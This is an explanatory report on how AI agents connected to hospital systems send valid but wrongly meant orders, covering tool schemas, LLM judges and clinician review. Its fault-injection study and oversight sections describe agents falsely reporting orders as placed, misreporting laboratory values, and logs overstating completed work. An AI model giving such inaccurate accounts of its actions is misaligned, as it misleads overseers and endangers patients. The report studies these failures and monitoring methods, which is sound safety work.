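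Messages to hospital systems pass through similar steps. In HL7 version 2, a vertical bar (|) typed into a note ends the field early and pushes the remaining text into the wrong field, unless the tool server or interface engine marks the bar as ordinary text. The agent would be blamed for this error too, even if its log showed a perfect order. Yang and colleagues did not test hospital software, so their rates for Windows shells don't show how often this happens in hospitals, but their method of inspecting each step would work wherever the receiver has fixed rules for reading a message.

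INTACT treats the agent's call as the intention, regardless of what the user wanted. This limit matters more in medicine than in programming. If the agent orders potassium chloride with a dose of "40, mg", INTACT would deliver exactly that order to the pharmacy.

### What a better model would change

Developers have since surpassed every model scored in these tests. The most outdated results are those from FHIR-AgentBench, the Keio study, and the tests of irregular tools and table mapping, which used models from 2025 or earlier. The models that repeated orders were small even for 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more recent, but their results still reflect early 2026 and are not an upper limit on what agents can do.

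Stronger models will probably make many of these failures less often. An agent can learn to follow the link from a prescription to its drug, or to look at one record before it searches for a code. In these cases the right meaning was available, but the agent did not look for it. This supports Marro and Torr's expectation that agents will connect systems that were too expensive to connect by hand. The altered commands are different because the agents had already written them correctly. No model can find a unit that appears neither in the record nor in the tool's description.

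The evidence supports fixing meaning in advance, but written rules also need to be enforced. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model by 2026 standards, read a real hospital's data almost perfectly when people had chosen the tables and codes for it. But Claude 4 Sonnet forgot to turn on the lamp despite a written rule, so the tool itself should reject a dose without a unit.

Supporters of runtime checks have their best argument so far in the orders that agents described but never placed, since checking the record would reveal that they were missing, whichever model was used. But the check also has to read the record correctly. Suppose an agent orders famotidine, then looks for the order in the wrong field, as o4-mini did. It finds nothing, concludes that the order was lost and places another. A check written by someone who knows where that system stores drug names would avoid the duplicate, so runtime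 checks depend on the same local knowledge as the mapping.

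## Do tool protocols state what a value means?

Someone at the hospital probably knows that the pharmacy system reads doses in milligrams, and where it stores drug names, but an agent can use that knowledge only if it appears somewhere the agent looks. Agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) look mainly in the tool definition. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, a fourfold increase within the year. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP, but a gap in what tool definitions can express would affect many tools.

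### What a tool definition contains

The current Model Context Protocol specification gives a definition five parts that bear on meaning:

| Part | What it contains | What the protocol requires |
|---|---|---|
| Name | An identifier, such as `order_medication` | Should be unique within one server |
| Description | An explanation in ordinary language | No check against what the tool does |
| Input schema | The arguments and their types | The server must validate every call |
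| Output schema (optional) | The structure of the result | The server must follow it, and the application should check |
| Behaviour hints (optional) | Four yes-or-no statements about the tool | Applications must distrust them unless they trust the server |

Only the two schemas lead to automatic checks. A schema can also include a description of each argument, which is the obvious place to write "dose in milligrams". The model may read that description, but a validator doesn't check the value against it.

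The specification's weather examples show how a message can omit a unit. One sample tool returns a sentence containing "72°F". The structured result of the temperature tool described earlier is just 22.5, so anyone who sees it without the schema has to guess the unit. The protocol also recommends including a text copy of structured data for older applications, but in the example that copy repeats the number without a unit.

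The behaviour hints date from March 2025. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy existing data, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists cautious defaults. Unless the tool's author states otherwise, an application should assume that the tool writes, may destroy data and is unsafe to repeat.

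All four hints describe the operation as a whole, so none can express a unit or a code list. A developer can also set a hint incorrectly in good faith, for example by marking a tool that adds an allergy as non-destructive without knowing that the hospital's system works in snapshot mode and replaces the whole list. A Model Context Protocol interest group is reviewing the hints because six separate proposals would change them.

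### A dose without a unit

Here is the definition of a simple ordering tool:

```
{
  "name": "order_medication",
  "description": "Order a medication for a patient",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "drug": { "type": "string" },
      "dose": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["drug", "dose"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the physician has asked for 40 mEq of potassium chloride. An agent could express the dose in several ways:

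| What the agent sends | Validation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `"dose": 40` | Passes | 75 times too small if the server assumes mg |
| `"dose": 2982` | Passes | 75 times too large if the server assumes mEq |
| `"dose": "40 mEq"` | Fails, because the dose is text | No order |
| `"dose": 40, "unit": "mEq"` | Passes | The server may ignore the unit |

Only the third call fails, although it states the dose clearly. Since November 2025, the protocol has called for servers to return such errors in a form that lets the model correct itself. The natural correction is to send the number 40, which passes validation but omits the unit, leaving the order less clear than the one the validator rejected.

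The fourth call passes because JSON Schema, the notation for these definitions, accepts unlisted arguments unless the schema's author forbids them. A server that reads only `drug` and `dose` will discard the unit and report success. HL7 version 2 receivers do much the same with a segment they don't expect.

### Adding a required unit

The author can close both gaps by changing part of the input schema:

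```
"properties": {
  "drug": { "type": "string" },
  "dose": { "type": "number" },
  "unit": { "type": "string", "enum": ["mEq", "mmol", "mg"] }
},
"required": ["drug", "dose", "unit"],
"additionalProperties": false
```

A call with only the number 40 now fails, and so does one with a unit outside the list. The main benefit is that the model, which receives the order, now sets the unit instead of the tool server's author, who never saw the order. If the instruction included "mEq", most models will copy it correctly.

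If the physician said only "Give 40 of K", however, the agent still has to choose one of the schema's three units, and both 40 mg and 40 mEq would pass validation. A required field can therefore lead an agent to guess when it should ask. Adding "not stated" to the list would let the agent report that the unit is missing, provided the server then refuses to place the order.

The schema also doesn't control what happens after validation. The server might check the unit, drop it, and build the same HL7 message with milligrams as before. "Dose" is still ambiguous too, because it could mean the amount given each time or the total for a day. If the order is for twice a day, confusing these meanings would halve or double the amount the patient receives each day, even if the number and unit are correct.

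### What three revisions added

In June 2025, Model Context Protocol introduced structured tool output and elicitation, which lets a server request information from the user during a task. Model Context Protocol (2025) originally limited structured output to a JSON object, a set of named values, with an optional schema. An ordering tool could use it to return the dose and unit that the pharmacy stored, so the agent could notice the "mg". But the server has to read those values back from the pharmacy system. If it copies them from the agent's call, the reply will match the schema but won't show what the pharmacy stored.

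Elicitation is the more interesting addition for semantic mismatch because the question can go to the person who gave the instruction. The July 2026 revision changed how it works. For the potassium order, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The agent calls the tool with a dose of 40 and no unit.
2. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, with a question and a form that lists the permitted units.
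3. The application shows the form to the physician, who selects mEq.
4. The application repeats the call with the physician's answer attached.
5. The server places the order.

The server's developer still has to anticipate the problem. The protocol makes asking optional, and if a server fills in milligrams by default, no missing unit will prompt a question. A strict schema can also keep the question from reaching the physician. If the unit is required, validation will normally reject a call without it at the first step and return the error to the model, which may then fill in the unit itself. For information that only a person can supply, making the argument optional and then asking for it may be safer than requiring it.

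The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol improved these forms. Its change list includes menus with readable labels that let the user select one or several options, and default values for text, numbers and menus. A menu works well for a question about units. A default could undo that benefit, because a busy physician may accept a form with "mg" already selected and so approve the pharmacy system's old assumption.

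The July 2026 revision allows much richer rules. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind it explains that input schemas had previously been limited at the top level to a type, a list of arguments and a list of required ones. An author could still restrict a single argument to fixed values. GitHub's search tool does this with its sort order, in an example from Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*. What authors could not do was make the permitted values of one argument depend on another. Now they can:

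```
"if":   { "properties": { "drug": { "const": "potassium chloride" } } },
"then": { "properties": { "unit": { "enum": ["mEq", "mmol"] } } }
```

This rule rejects an order for 40 mg of potassium chloride, which passed the earlier checks. It is the first check in the example that depends on pharmacy knowledge, so someone with that knowledge has to write it.

The rule also compares text exactly, so it does not apply to "Potassium chloride" with a capital letter, and 40 mg passes again. A drug code would be more reliable than a name. Rules for a whole hospital formulary would make the schema very long, so a server would probably do better to look up the permitted units in its own drug table. Applications written for earlier versions of MCP may not support the new rules, which is another reason to enforce them on the server.

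Two other changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) affect orders. MCP no longer lets an application resume an interrupted reply, and if the connection breaks, the application must send the request again under a new ID. The server therefore cannot use the ID to recognize a repeated order, so a tool that places orders needs its own argument for an idempotency key.

Servers must also state how long an application may keep a copy of the tool list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Suppose a hospital changes the unit of `dose` from milligrams to milliequivalents and updates only the description. An agent that still has the old description will convert the dose to milligrams and send 2,982, which the server will accept as milliequivalents. Giving the changed tool a new name would avoid this, because a call to the old name would fail.

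### How accurate are the descriptions?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared what tool descriptions promised with what the code did. They collected 10,831 public MCP servers in March 2025, extracted each tool's description and program code, and had a language model, gpt-4o-mini, list the discrepancies. The team then grouped the results into 18 kinds of problem. These are the ones most relevant to meaning:

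| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tool name repeated elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Wrong meaning given for an argument | 3,449 |
| No description of what the tool returns | 3,093 |
| No description of an argument | 1,285 |
| Behaviour that the description leaves out | 931 |
| Side effects missing from the description | 773 |
| Wrong type given for an argument | 203 |

Wrong meanings were 17 times as common as wrong types. We would expect roughly this pattern if developers notice type errors when their programs crash but get no similar warning about wrong meanings. Wang and colleagues attribute it to developers writing the code first and treating the description as an afterthought.

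The repeated names, reported for 73% of servers, cause trouble mainly when an agent connects to several servers at once. In that case, the protocol recommends that applications add a prefix to names such as `read_file`. A hospital could still run into the problem if two servers both offered `get_medications`, one for drugs the patient takes at home and one for drugs given on the ward.

The counts need some caution because gpt-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, may have misread some of the code, and because the paper refers to the same figures variously as servers, tools and cases. The study also covered only public servers from MCP's first months. Hospital servers may have better descriptions, since fewer people write them and more is at stake. Mastouri and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 856 tools in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw and 56% did not clearly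 state the tool's purpose.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether descriptions affect which tool a model picks. They wrote good and poor versions of the descriptions for ten types of server, then gave gpt-4o-mini 1,000 requests that ranged from "Read file" to a detailed instruction with a file path.

| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
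| States what the tool is for and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Matches the code and the arguments | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Covers arguments, results and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Is concise | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

A clear statement of purpose mattered most for vague requests. For detailed requests, accuracy mattered slightly more than purpose. In a second test, the researchers rewrote the description of one server in each group of five real servers that did the same job. The model chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

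Both tests measured which tool the model chose, so neither shows whether it then filled in the arguments correctly. The second result also implies a risk for hospitals. Because the model could not see the code, a confident description would presumably make it just as likely to choose a faulty tool as a sound one. It might well choose an ordering tool that is described as accepting doses in mEq, but stores them as mg, over a tool with a vague and harmless description.

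### Tools generated from older interfaces

Many MCP tools are thin layers over interfaces that existed before agents. Mastouri and colleagues examined 114 official servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on a company's existing web interface. Of the 87 that relied on it entirely, 92% only passed on the agent's arguments and returned the reply. Any assumption that human developers were expected to know about the old interface therefore still applies, but the agent isn't told about it unless somebody adds it to the new description. Pan and Hou's Agent-First design is meant to avoid this kind of direct copying.

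Companies often publish formal descriptions of their interfaces in a notation called OpenAPI. Mastouri and colleagues built AutoMCP, a program that turns these descriptions into MCP tools, and used it on 77 interfaces. They ran 2,190 of the resulting tools, and 1,666 (76%) worked. Most failures were due to wrong or missing login details, incomplete web addresses, or required headers that the OpenAPI file did not mention. After an automatic repair step that compared each file with the company's documentation, 2,063 tools (94.2%) worked. All 151 tools for the payment company Stripe had failed at first, and all of them worked after a repair to the login details.

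That saves an impressive amount of labour. For tools that changed data, the researchers also made a second request to confirm the change rather than relying on a success message alone. But they told the model which tool to use and supplied valid values for its arguments, so a model given the correct dose of 2,982 could pass the test even if the tool's description omitted "mg". Only 4 of the 524 failures involved a mismatch between an argument's declared and actual type. All four came from GitLab, a service for software projects, whose file described a project's ID as a whole number when the service treated it as text.

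AutoMCP takes its tool descriptions from the OpenAPI file, so it can't add a unit that the file leaves out. Repairing the file from documentation might add the unit if the documentation mentions it, but the repair step in this study covered only login details, addresses and headers. For an older hospital system, generated tools would save much of the programming, but someone would still have to find out what the values mean locally.

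### When the receiver is another agent

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 for agents that delegate work to other agents. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills, largely in ordinary language, instead of listing operations with an input schema for each. The two agents then exchange messages that can contain text, files or structured data, and the receiving agent can pause a task to ask for more information.

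The physician's agent could send the potassium order to the pharmacy's agent as "potassium chloride, 40 mEq, only if the repeat level is still low". This would include the unit and also the condition, which the old order form had no place for. If the physician's agent wrote only "potassium chloride, 40", no schema would reject the message, and the pharmacy's agent would have to notice the omission. It may be better able to do so than a distant agent, since the pharmacy can give it local instructions about units.

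The pharmacy's agent still has to enter the order in the old system, probably through a tool call. Delegation helps by moving the translation to an organization that knows its own software, but somebody there has to define the tool properly. Neither Agent2Agent nor MCP supplies the medical definitions, which have to come from a standard such as FHIR, with its coded units and modifier elements.

### Connections to hospital records in late 2026

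On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect ChatGPT to Epic, a widely used electronic health record (EHR) system. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists suggested questions, including what has changed since a patient's last visit and which recent laboratory results need review. The connection uses FHIR. Clinicians sign in with their own Epic accounts and see only the records they already have permission to open.

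OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the plugin's connection to Epic as "currently read-only" and states that it cannot update records, place orders or message patients. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports the same limit. Caution about letting tools change data is also common outside medicine. Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 official MCP servers with the underlying interfaces and found that the servers' tools covered 19% of the operations that read data, 11% of those that create or change it, and 7% of those that delete it.

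Read-only access prevents the potassium error in its original form, because the agent never sends an order. The agent can still misread a record, and a physician who relies on its summary may then place a wrong order by hand. The agent that missed a famotidine prescription in FHIR-AgentBench made that mistake while only reading data.

OpenAI had physicians rate the connected system's answers on 27 kinds of clinical task, and they rated 99.1% of responses safe across 4,363 ratings. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the lowest score, 97.9% of 284 tasks, was for reviewing medication history and safety. That is about six unsafe answers, in the area where codes, units and discontinued drugs cause the most trouble. An answer rated safe may still misread the record. If it omits a prescription, it can look reasonable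 to a reviewer who doesn't check the chart.

OpenAI advises hospitals to test the connection first in a separate Epic environment with invented patients. This is a sensible way to check logins and permissions, but invented records are likely to be tidier than real ones and may lack the local codes and old fields that mislead agents. A hospital would learn more about what the values mean by also comparing the system's answers with a sample of real charts, once it has permission to use them. In its set-up instructions, OpenAI also advises administrators who see an error while creating a connection to check whether the connection already exists before trying again, because a second attempt could create a duplicate.

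Epic has its own plans for agents:

| Connection | Status in late 2026 | Access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Epic | Available to approved organizations | Read only |
| Agents built in Epic's Agent Factory | Early adopters, with wide release in 2027 | Can act across workflows |
| Epic's agents to outside tools, through MCP | Planned for 2027 | Depends on the outside tool |
| Outside agents to Epic, through MCP | Planned for 2027 | Not yet announced |

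Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports that hospital staff can build agents in Agent Factory without writing code. One early adopter, ECU Health, uses an agent to summarize patient transfer requests and estimates that it saves 20 hours a week. Summarizing is fairly low-risk. If staff later build agents that place orders, they may know the clinical work well but very little about how a connected pharmacy system reads a dose.

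Epic's plan for outside agents is newer. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with other companies, announced incoming MCP connections at a conference in November. Papajani gave no release month and did not specify which functions outside agents could use, so it is unclear whether they will be able to write to the record.

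Brendan Keeler, who leads interoperability work at the consultancy HTD Health, told the same session that "MCP is just an API" and would inherit the limits of the functions Epic makes available. He noted that software operating the screens can sometimes do more than software using the official interface, which gives developers a reason to use the screens when the interface lacks a function. Seth Howard, an Epic executive, replied that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run.

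Another advantage of a direct connection is that its developer can require a unit in every drug order and reject calls without one. An agent that works through the screen has to rely on labels written for people, such as the "complete" button that misled nurses in Columbus. But if Epic's incoming tools are read-only or lack a function that hospitals need, some developers will probably use the screen anyway.

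## Can a check catch a valid message with the wrong meaning?

A check can catch a mistaken order for 40 mg of potassium chloride only if it has some information about what the order was supposed to mean. A hospital can write part of that information into fixed rules, or have a second language model judge the agent's work. Most hospitals would also expect a clinician to approve the order.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compares rules with model judges by injecting errors. One error changes the unit from mEq to mg but leaves the number unchanged, which is the mistake in the potassium order.

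### 416 faults in otherwise correct runs

Ghafouri started from correct runs on MedAgentBench, the simulated record system that MedGuard's developers also used for their tests. Two open-weight agents, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted 315 tasks twice each. The tasks were the benchmark's original 300 and 15 new ones about replacing potassium or magnesium, added because only three of the originals required a medication order. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of fixed rules, called the step checker. Where no suitable agent run existed, Ghafouri scripted one from the reference solutions. This gave 193 correct runs.

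The log of each run contains the task, the agent's requests and reasoning, the server's replies and the final answer. Ghafouri copied the logs and put one error into each copy, which produced 416 faulty logs of eight types. Six open-weight models then read correct and faulty logs separately and judged whether each one contained an error.

A judge that flagged every log would catch all 416 faults and be useless. Ghafouri therefore matched each faulty log with the correct log it came from and calculated a score called paired discrimination:

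Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) ÷ n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty log, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct one. If a judge reads 60 pairs and flags only the faulty log in 50, only the correct log in 2, and both or neither in the other 8, its score is (50 − 2) ÷ 60 = 0.80. A judge that flags every log scores zero because b₁₀ and b₀₁ are both zero.

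With the whole log in view, the six judges averaged 0.75. The best two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, scored 0.81.

### Where rules fail and where judges fail

The table shows how many faults the step checker caught and how many a majority of the judges caught when they could read the whole log.

| Fault | What Ghafouri changed | Logs | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A request uses another patient's number | 60 | 100% | 100% |
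| Wrong dose | The dose is ten times too large or too small | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Unit swap | The number stays and the unit changes | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored result | The agent orders, or fails to order, against the laboratory value | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped test | The agent orders without looking up the required result | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | The agent cites a value that contradicts the server's reply | 60 | 70% | 35% |
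| False completion | The agent reports an order that it never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | A valid code names a different test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The judges did best on swapped units and wrong codes, which are valid in form and so pass an ordinary validator. A majority of judges flagged all 120 of these errors. The checker flagged 18 of the unit swaps and none of the wrong codes.

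The checker's rules covered patient identity, dosing, required laboratory tests and whether the agent's report matched its actions, but not clinical codes. Its score of zero probably reflects that missing rule, so it is weaker evidence against rules than it looks. A rule that allows only mEq or mmol for potassium chloride would catch that unit swap every time. But somebody has to think of the rule first, whereas the judges caught these errors without a rule for each drug.

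On misreported values, by contrast, the checker did better than the judges. Suppose the server returns a potassium level of 3.1 and the agent reports 3.9. A program can compare the two numbers, and the checker caught 70% of such errors. A majority of judges caught only 35%. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge had passed a log with a misreported value. In nine of them, the judge's explanation acknowledged the contradiction, but the judge passed the log anyway.

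Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the faults. The table shows that the checker caught every fault of five types and the judges caught every unit swap and wrong code, so the dozen or so faults that both missed must all be misreported values, about one in five of the 60.

Adding more judges helped much less than adding rules. All six judges together scored about 0.85, while the best one alone scored 0.81. The gain was small because the judges tended to miss the same faults. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise argues that a model acting as a second reader for a clinician improves safety only if the two don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Medical training didn't guarantee a better judge. MedGemma 27B, a medically tuned model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size missed none.

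The rates would probably be different in a hospital. Each faulty log had a single error in an otherwise correct run, whereas one real error can lead to another, as when an agent misreads a laboratory value and then correctly calculates a dose from the wrong value. The tasks were short, and all used one simulated system. Ghafouri scripted 32 of the 34 correct runs that contained a medication order, so most of the dose errors were in tidier logs than an agent would produce. Fixed rules assigned the levels of potential harm, and no clinician reviewed them. The judges were modest open-weight models, and a frontier model might well do better on misreported values.

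### A judge needs the replies, not the explanation

Ghafouri also varied how much of the log the judges could read. These results are for judges that had instructions to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the fault | Δ, final answer changed | Correct logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
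| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Any judge that sees only the answer, however good, would score near zero in the first row, because those faults leave the answer unchanged. The correct and faulty logs look identical to such a judge, so it can tell them apart only by luck. Raw detection rates can hide this. With a more general instruction, the answer-only judges flagged 89% of the most dangerous faults, but all 12 of those faults left the answer unchanged, so the judges had no way to distinguish them from correct work.

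The record system's replies made the largest difference after that, raising the overall score by 0.39 and the score for misreported values by 0.64, because a judge without the reply has nothing to compare the reported value with. False alarms also fell sharply, presumably because the judge had the laboratory result that justified an order.

Giving the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. A plausible argument that repeats the wrong number may make the number more believable. A hospital using a judge to find mismatches should therefore be wary of giving it the agent's reasoning.

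For the same reason, the perfect score on unit swaps is limited evidence that a judge would catch the error in the potassium order. In Ghafouri's faulty logs, the judge could read "mg" in the agent's request. In the potassium example, the tool server adds the unit after the agent's request, so the log looks the same whether the server adds the wrong unit or correctly adds milliequivalents. A judge might object to the missing unit, but it would object just as often when the server added the right one. MedAgentBench doesn't save the orders it receives, so none of the judges had a stored order to read.

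Local codes may cause similar trouble. A judge may recognize a LOINC code from its training, but that training doesn't help with a hospital's own code for breathing rate. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers some support for giving the judge local information. Its checker, which looked for errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, found more real errors and raised fewer false alarms when it could retrieve local context.

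### Why most warnings can be wrong

More than half of Ghafouri's logs were faulty, but a hospital would hardly use an agent that failed so often. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 actions and 1% of them are faulty. Gemma 3 27B caught 85% of faults. The paper gives its false-alarm rate as 3%, but the figure before rounding must be close to 2.6%, or 5 of the 193 correct logs. The expected warnings are then:

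- correct warnings: 100 × 0.85 = 85
- false warnings: 9,900 × 0.026 = 257
- share of warnings that are right: 85 ÷ (85 + 257) = 25%

Three out of four warnings would be false, even though the judge rarely flags a correct action, because there are 99 correct actions for every faulty one. If 5% of actions were faulty, 63% of the warnings would be right, and if 25% were faulty, about 92% would be.

The true rate of violations depends on the agent. Across all 1,260 runs in the study, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules. Among the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, 1.5% did. A judge's warnings therefore become less reliable as the agent improves, even if the judge stays the same.

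The judge with the highest score may not be the best choice when faults are rare. The figures below apply the published rates to the same 10,000 actions and are approximate because the paper rounds its percentages.

| Judge | Δ | Faults caught, of 100 | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96 | 1,386 | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89 | 495 | 15% |
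| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85 | 257 | 25% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71 | 99 | 42% |

gpt-oss 120B finds the most faults, but somebody would have to read about 15 warnings for each one. gpt-oss 20B needs only two or three, at the price of missing 29 faults. Which is better depends mostly on who reads the warnings and how much time they have.

### How clinicians treat warnings

Hospitals have long experience with software that warns too often. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic medical center whose new system showed an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later assessment at the center classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, and the center withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

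If staff overrode 87% of the judge's warnings whether or not they were correct, they would act on only 11 of the 85 correct ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so clinicians also miss important ones.

Not every override is careless, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care, since a clinician may know of an exception or have already seen the same message. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, for example, describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, most often because they intended to repeat the measurement (283 cases).

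A reasonable override can still discard useful evidence. The VA nurse practitioner who dismissed a false interaction warning was right about the drugs, but the warning was also a sign that the identifiers were wrong. The override button usually gives clinicians no way to report that an alert makes no sense.

Most of a model's warnings can be sound when problems are common. In a trial at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, a model read clinicians' notes as they typed and flagged concerns about diagnosis and treatment. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, according to epocrates. Clinicians using the tool also wrote better treatment plans, but treatments failed about as often with it (2.2%) as without it (2.0%). Concerns about a treatment plan cover a much wider range of problems than a wrong unit in an order, so the trial does not show that a monitor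 for mismatches would be right as often.

### Asking a clinician to approve the order

In February 2026 Oracle Health extended its AI agent to draft orders for laboratory tests, imaging and prescriptions during a patient's visit. A physician then reviews and approves the orders (*Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, Becker's Hospital Review). Official guidance on AI tools that write clinical notes also relies on clinicians to verify the output. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of that guidance, found that this was the safeguard on which the documents most clearly agreed.

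Physicians have an advantage over any software check because they already know what they asked for, in this case 40 mEq. It is unclear whether they will notice when the draft differs. There is little direct evidence on drafted orders, and Ardic (2026) finds relatively few prospective evaluations of clinical agents in routine care, so the closest evidence comes from notes, messages and diagnostic advice.

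Reviewing notes clearly helps. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that when clinicians edited AI-drafted notes from 200 patient encounters, they most often changed clinical facts, including orders (40.0%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Clinicians evidently do read these parts of a note, where a mismatch would do the most harm.

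Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. TechTarget reports that physicians could still identify omissions when they reviewed AI-written discharge summaries. But a missing unit is particularly easy to overlook, since a physician who has just said "40 mEq" will tend to read "40" as 40 mEq.

Review also takes time that the agent was supposed to save. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the replies that a model drafted for patient messages, and the software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no answer (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025)). Researchers quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) found that physicians may take longer to edit a draft than to write the message themselves.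 If so, a busy clinician has a reason to edit less carefully.

Physicians also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did so. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of their suggestions contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large.

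Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and its cited sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it.

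The physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The numbers are also small. Still, if an agent attached a laboratory result and a dosing guideline to an order for 40 mg, the order would look well supported, and neither document would show that the unit was wrong.

### Active reviewers who miss the defect

Programmers who supervise coding agents face much the same problem as a physician who approves an order, and researchers can observe the programmers more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to do with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

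Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain this result. In 23 of those 65, the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its work. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't understand it.

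In the billing task, the program had to track a member's balance, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. It still passed the supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge. A more useful test, a charge followed by an equal refund, would have exposed the error because the balance should have been zero.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. It fits what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People reviewing an agent that is nearly always right see very few failures that would remind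 them to look closely.

### Summary, message or stored record?

A careful reviewer can still miss an error by checking the wrong source. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check the work of an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained two.

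The team then designed a clearer display that listed each requirement of the task, marked whether the agent had met it, and showed the agent's assumptions. Twelve people tested it against the original. They found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%). When they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. One likely reason is that the display took its information from the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick.

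A physician could review an agent's order in the form of a summary, the tool call itself, or the order as the pharmacy system now shows it. These reveal different errors:

| Error | Agent's summary | Tool call | Order in the pharmacy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes mg instead of mEq | May still read "40 mEq" | 40 mg | 40 mg |
| The agent omits the unit and the tool server adds mg | May still read "40 mEq" | 40 | 40 mg |
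| The agent never sends the order | "Order placed" | No call | No order |
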